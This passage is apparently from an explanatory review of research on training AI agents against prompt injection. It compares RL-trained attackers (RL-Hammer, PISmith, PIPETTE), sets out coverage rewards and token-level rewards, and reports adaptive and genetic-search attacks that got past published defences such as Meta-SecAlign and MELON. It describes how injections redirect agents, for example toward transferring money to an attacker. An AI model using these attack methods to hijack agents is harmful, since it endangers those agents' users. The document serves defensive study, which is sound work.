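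The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the model on each collection. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, with three attacks that neither had trained against. One attack used prewritten injections. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, had a language model revise the injection up to about 250 times per task. For each copy, the researchers reported the highest of the three attack success rates.

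They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains an agent to act on a contaminated input as it had acted on the clean one:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
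| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |

PISmith's attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but 40 tasks can't settle much. If the 19 and the 11 came from independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates would be

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.475 \times 0.525}{40} + \frac{0.275 \times 0.725}{40}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.21,$$

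which just includes zero. In fact both copies faced the same 40 tasks, so the strength of the evidence depends on how far their failures overlap. If the 11 tasks were all among the 19, the copies differed on eight tasks, always in the same direction, and chance alone would produce such a lopsided result less than 1% of the time. If the two sets of failures didn't overlap at all, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 19 to 11 about 20% of the time.

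The agreement between setups adds little evidence. Under reinforcement learning, the results for the two Llama-8B copies differ by a single task. The attackers were also almost equally successful against Llama-8B, breaking 27.32% and 25.18% of the practice tasks, so the two Llama-8B setups hardly test whether a more successful attacker gives better training. The two Qwen3-4B setups do test this, and they give opposite results.

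Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, called it "a small test, and a tough one". The researchers picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the untrained Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents fail in general.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that a more successful attacker makes training worse. He and colleagues claim only that a higher success rate does not guarantee a more robust agent, and their results support this fairly well. PISmith broke twice as many Qwen3-4B tasks as RL-Hammer did, but the agents trained on its attacks were not clearly better in either setup.

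### Mode collapse

He and colleagues suspect that the attackers underwent mode collapse, in which a model settles on a narrow set of outputs that reliably earn a reward. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 had the same problem, producing many questions about being invisible.

Suppose an agent is vulnerable to ten attack strategies. One attacker uses a single strategy and succeeds on 70% of the practice tasks, while another uses five strategies and succeeds on 30%. The first attacker has the better success rate, but training on its attacks may fix only one weakness, whereas training on the second attacker's may fix five. The remaining weaknesses matter because a criminal needs only one working strategy to attack the finished agent.

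RL-Hammer and PISmith both discourage repetition, but their measures apply to the wording of an attack. RL-Hammer can reward injections that differ in their words or in a numerical representation of the whole text. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the attacker earned this reward by changing capital letters, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text. PISmith rewards unpredictable word choice but reduces this reward once attacks start to succeed, which is when the attacker has a working attack to repeat.

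To measure variety of strategy, He and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details of the task such as names and account numbers.
2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. An algorithm finds 32 basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce the descriptions.
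4. For a new injection, another language model rates from 1 to 5 how completely the most relevant basic strategies explain it. The researchers rescale this rating to run from 0 to 1 and call it the Explainability Score.

Step 3 is a standard technique called sparse dictionary learning, which solves

$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma\rVert_F^2 + \alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}.$$

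Each column of $X$ is one description, each column of $D$ is one basic strategy (with length at most 1), and $\Gamma$ records how much of each strategy each description uses. The first term is large when the strategies reproduce the descriptions badly. The second, with weight $\alpha$, penalizes using many strategies for one description. Sorting each injection into a single group would not work as well, because an injection can combine two or three strategies.

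If an attacker kept finding new strategies, its growing collection should explain unfamiliar attacks better over time. The researchers checked this with the prewritten injections from their tests. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-8B, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after about the first 50 training steps.

The falling score raises some doubt about the measure, because adding attacks to a collection can't reduce the number of strategies it covers. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies crowded out rarer ones when the algorithm chose its 32. If so, the score reflects repetition as well as coverage. They also haven't checked the language model's ratings against human judgments.

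### A reward for new strategies

PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built, has an attacking stage and a training stage. In the attacking stage, the attacker earns the usual reward for success plus a coverage reward:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = s \times (1 - E)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $E$ is the attack's Explainability Score, which measures how well the strategies already found explain it. A successful attack gets a reward of 0.1 if $E = 0.9$ and 0.8 if $E = 0.2$. A failed attack gets no reward however original it is, so the attacker gains nothing by writing nonsense.

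Every 25 training steps, the system rebuilds its set of strategies and adds recent successes that scored below 0.5. A strategy that was new in one period therefore earns little reward in the next. The system also keeps its old records, because an attacker could otherwise rotate between a few strategies and collect the same rewards again. It scales each reward separately before adding them, so that the all-or-nothing reward for success doesn't outweigh the coverage reward.

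Beutel and colleagues had also rewarded new tactics, but they compared the attacks themselves, while PIPETTE compares written descriptions of how each attack works. PIPETTE can also detect when a new attack is a mixture of old ones.

PIPETTE's attacker broke 70.54% of the practice tasks against Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's broke 68.75%. After reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks, the worst result was 8 failures in 40 tasks, compared with 19 for PISmith's attacks. After supervised fine-tuning, it was 1 failure, compared with 5. Because PIPETTE's and PISmith's attackers had nearly the same success rate, this is better evidence for the importance of coverage than the comparison between PISmith and RL-Hammer. PIPETTE's attacks also gave the best defence on Llama-8B, with 4 failures after reinforcement learning and 2 after supervised fine-tuning, but there its attacker had a much higher success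 rate than the others, at 41.07%.

PIPETTE's attacker also worked on more tasks in each training step, 12 compared with 4 for the other two attackers. Over 250 steps, it visited each task about five times on average, while the others visited each less than twice. Its 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B may have been more varied partly because they came from more visits to more tasks. He and colleagues acknowledge that the collections differ in size and sampling, and say they haven't shown that low coverage is the only cause of the gap.

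### Teaching the agent to carry on working

An agent that gives up whenever a document looks suspicious is safe from injections but not very useful. Supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40.21% to 15.46%. Some of the low failure counts after supervised fine-tuning may therefore come from agents that had become worse at tasks in general.

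In the first experiments, reinforcement learning gave the agent a reward of 1 if it finished the user's task and ignored the injection, and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignored the injection but then stopped working on the task therefore got the same reward of 0 as one that sent the attacker a file.

PIPETTE's training stage adds two things. First, it trains the agent to reason before each action about whether the latest data contains an instruction and whether its planned action serves the user's request. The agent learns the format for this reasoning from examples it wrote itself, and a language model then rewards it for making both checks.

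The second addition gives feedback on each token $y$ (a word or word fragment) that the agent writes. During training the developers know exactly which text is the injection. They can therefore ask how likely the agent would have been to write that token if somebody had told it to ignore the injection, and how likely if somebody had told it to obey:

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y) = \log\frac{P(y \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(y \mid \text{told to obey it})}$$

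If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, and training makes that token somewhat more likely. If they are swapped, the score is −1.1. The agent doesn't get this help after release, but by then it should have learned to act as if it still had it.

The researchers tested each part's contribution on Qwen3-4B. The prewritten injections worked on 46.19% of tasks before training, 3.57% after plain reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks, and 1.43% with both additions, so most of the resistance came from ordinary training on a good collection of attacks. The additions mainly kept the agent useful, raising the share of users' tasks it completed under attack from 45.48% to 58.10%. On clean tasks, the trained agent completed 63 of 97, slightly more than the untrained model's 60.

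Against the genetic search, the stronger of the two attacks that revise their injections, PIPETTE also did better than earlier defences that train the agent:

| Model | No added defence | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | Not compared | 10.0% |

These rates come from the same 40 tasks, so 2.5% is a single failure. TAP found no failures against Llama-8B with PIPETTE, but with only 40 tasks, the true rate on tasks like these could be as high as about 7%. On Qwen3.6-27B, the defence also reduced the share of users' tasks completed under TAP's attack from 97.5% to 87.5%.

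### Two senses of "adaptive"

Good results against known attacks have often misled researchers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In previously reported tests, attacks on most of these defences had almost never succeeded. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored an attack to each defence, gave it plenty of computing power, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

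Three of the defences trained a model on attacks. Meta-SecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed set of injections, but a genetic search raised it to 96%. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against StruQ and against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues compared this with early work on images, where networks trained against weak or precomputed attacks failed against better ones. In their view, training has given meaningful robustness only when it keeps generating attacks against the current model, as Mądry and colleagues' method does, and only against the kinds of attack it used.

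PIPETTE falls short of that standard because its attacker collects attacks only against the original agent. A single round can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the trained agent, as He and colleagues recognise. They worry that in a second round an attacker would succeed too rarely to learn anything, much as Microsoft's attackers did without a head start.

Training against an adversary doesn't guarantee a robust defence either. DataSentinel, another of the 12 defences, uses a detector trained with a min-max objective. The attackers still got the protected model to do their task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

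These results show what a determined attacker can do, but they don't measure the risk from an ordinary one. Nasr and colleagues ignored the resources an attack would need, on the principle that a defence shouldn't count as secure if somebody can break it with a day on a computing cluster. They still thought detectors were worth using to stop unsophisticated attackers.

He and colleagues point out that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. In machine learning, an adaptive attacker usually knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it, which they call "defense-adaptive". In security, an adaptive attacker tries something, watches the result and tries again, which they call "iterative-adaptive".

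Results for MELON, one of the 12 defences, show that the difference matters. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. A search that could make repeated attempts but had no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues gave it a full description of the defence, it succeeded 95% of the time.

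PIPETTE's developers assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they tested it only against attackers who keep trying. Both searches used their standard instructions, which didn't mention PIPETTE's two checks. An attacker who knew about the checks might write an injection that passes them. The developers also used a small 4-billion-parameter model to write the injections, and they acknowledge that an attacker with a larger budget might succeed more often.

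Meta-SecAlign's results suggest how much the attacker's strength could matter. The genetic search in PIPETTE's tests comes from Nasr and colleagues, whose own version broke Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time, while He and colleagues, using a small attacker on Llama-8B, succeeded only 12.5% of the time. The tasks and models may have differed, and Llama-8B was hard to hijack even without a defence, so the gap doesn't measure the attacker's strength alone. It is still a good reason not to treat PIPETTE's 2.5% as final.

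Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of scenarios, the participants collectively broke every one, while the search broke 69%, so a developer who relied on the search alone would have missed nearly a third of the failures. The participants had a large advantage because only one of them had to succeed on each scenario, so the result doesn't mean that a typical person beats the search. It is also consistent with OpenAI's 2026 result, in which GPT-Red, a much more heavily trained attacker, scored higher than human red teamers.

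### Separating training attacks from test attacks

A program that stored all 7,132 of PISmith's attacks and blocked exact copies would score perfectly against that collection but fail as soon as somebody changed a word. Attacks used for training can show whether the training had any effect, but they can't serve as an independent test, because of the overfitting that Christiano warned of in 2021.

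Nasr and colleagues think the problem is worse in security than elsewhere in machine learning. A model that has overfitted to common cases may still be useful for them, but an attacker will look for uncommon ones. The researchers recommend testing with strong automated attacks, but warn developers not to make resistance to those particular attacks their goal.

Running the same attacker again after training is a better test than replaying its old attacks, because the attacker can write new ones. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* fine-tuned three families of models and then repeated the attack. Its success rates fell from 49–91% to 8–31% on Qwen models, but by no more than 3 percentage points on Llama models. Even the Qwen result shows resistance only to that attacker's methods, and another attacker may use different ones.

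He and colleagues kept training and testing further apart. Their tests used attacks from different programs than training did, and took the user's requests and the attacker's goals from different benchmarks. The separation isn't complete, because AgentDyn extends AgentDojo. The two share tools for email, calendars and banking, and some of the attacker's goals are similar, such as transferring money to the attacker's account.

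To counter mode collapse, OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defenders. Wallace and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker became good mainly at beating that defender, did worse against others, and was more likely to collapse into a few strategies.

Because OpenAI's defenders resist different attacks, an attacker has to vary its attacks to succeed, and OpenAI doesn't need a language model to decide what counts as a new strategy. But this method takes many models and a great deal of computing power. PIPETTE needs only one defender, which suits a university laboratory, though its reward is only as good as the ratings it is based on. Nobody has published a direct comparison of the two methods. Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of GPT-Red's finished attacks mostly by reading them, so it is hard to say how well the population of defenders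 worked.

OpenAI's held-out tests of GPT-5.6 differ in what they kept from the model during training:

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | What was not new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks | The individual attacks | The attacker and the kinds of task | Resisted over half |
| One set of tasks from each field, such as web search | The tasks | The attacker and the field | Resisted over half |
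| All tasks in which an agent writes software | The whole field | The attacker | Resisted over half |
| Recreated 2025 contest | The scenarios, with attacks written against GPT-5.6 itself | The attacker | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from the same contest | The attackers and their attacks | Nothing, but the attacks were written for older models | None succeeded |

Some of GPT-5.6's failures may come from errors in the tests, since Wallace and colleagues note that mislabelled or ambiguous cases can keep any model from a perfect score.

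GPT-Red supplied the training attacks and also wrote the attacks in four of the five tests. The human attacks came from a different source, but they were fixed, and Nasr and colleagues had shown that a perfect score against fixed attacks can mean little. A harder test would use an attacker that had no part in the training, knew how OpenAI had trained the model, and could practise on GPT-5.6 before the test.
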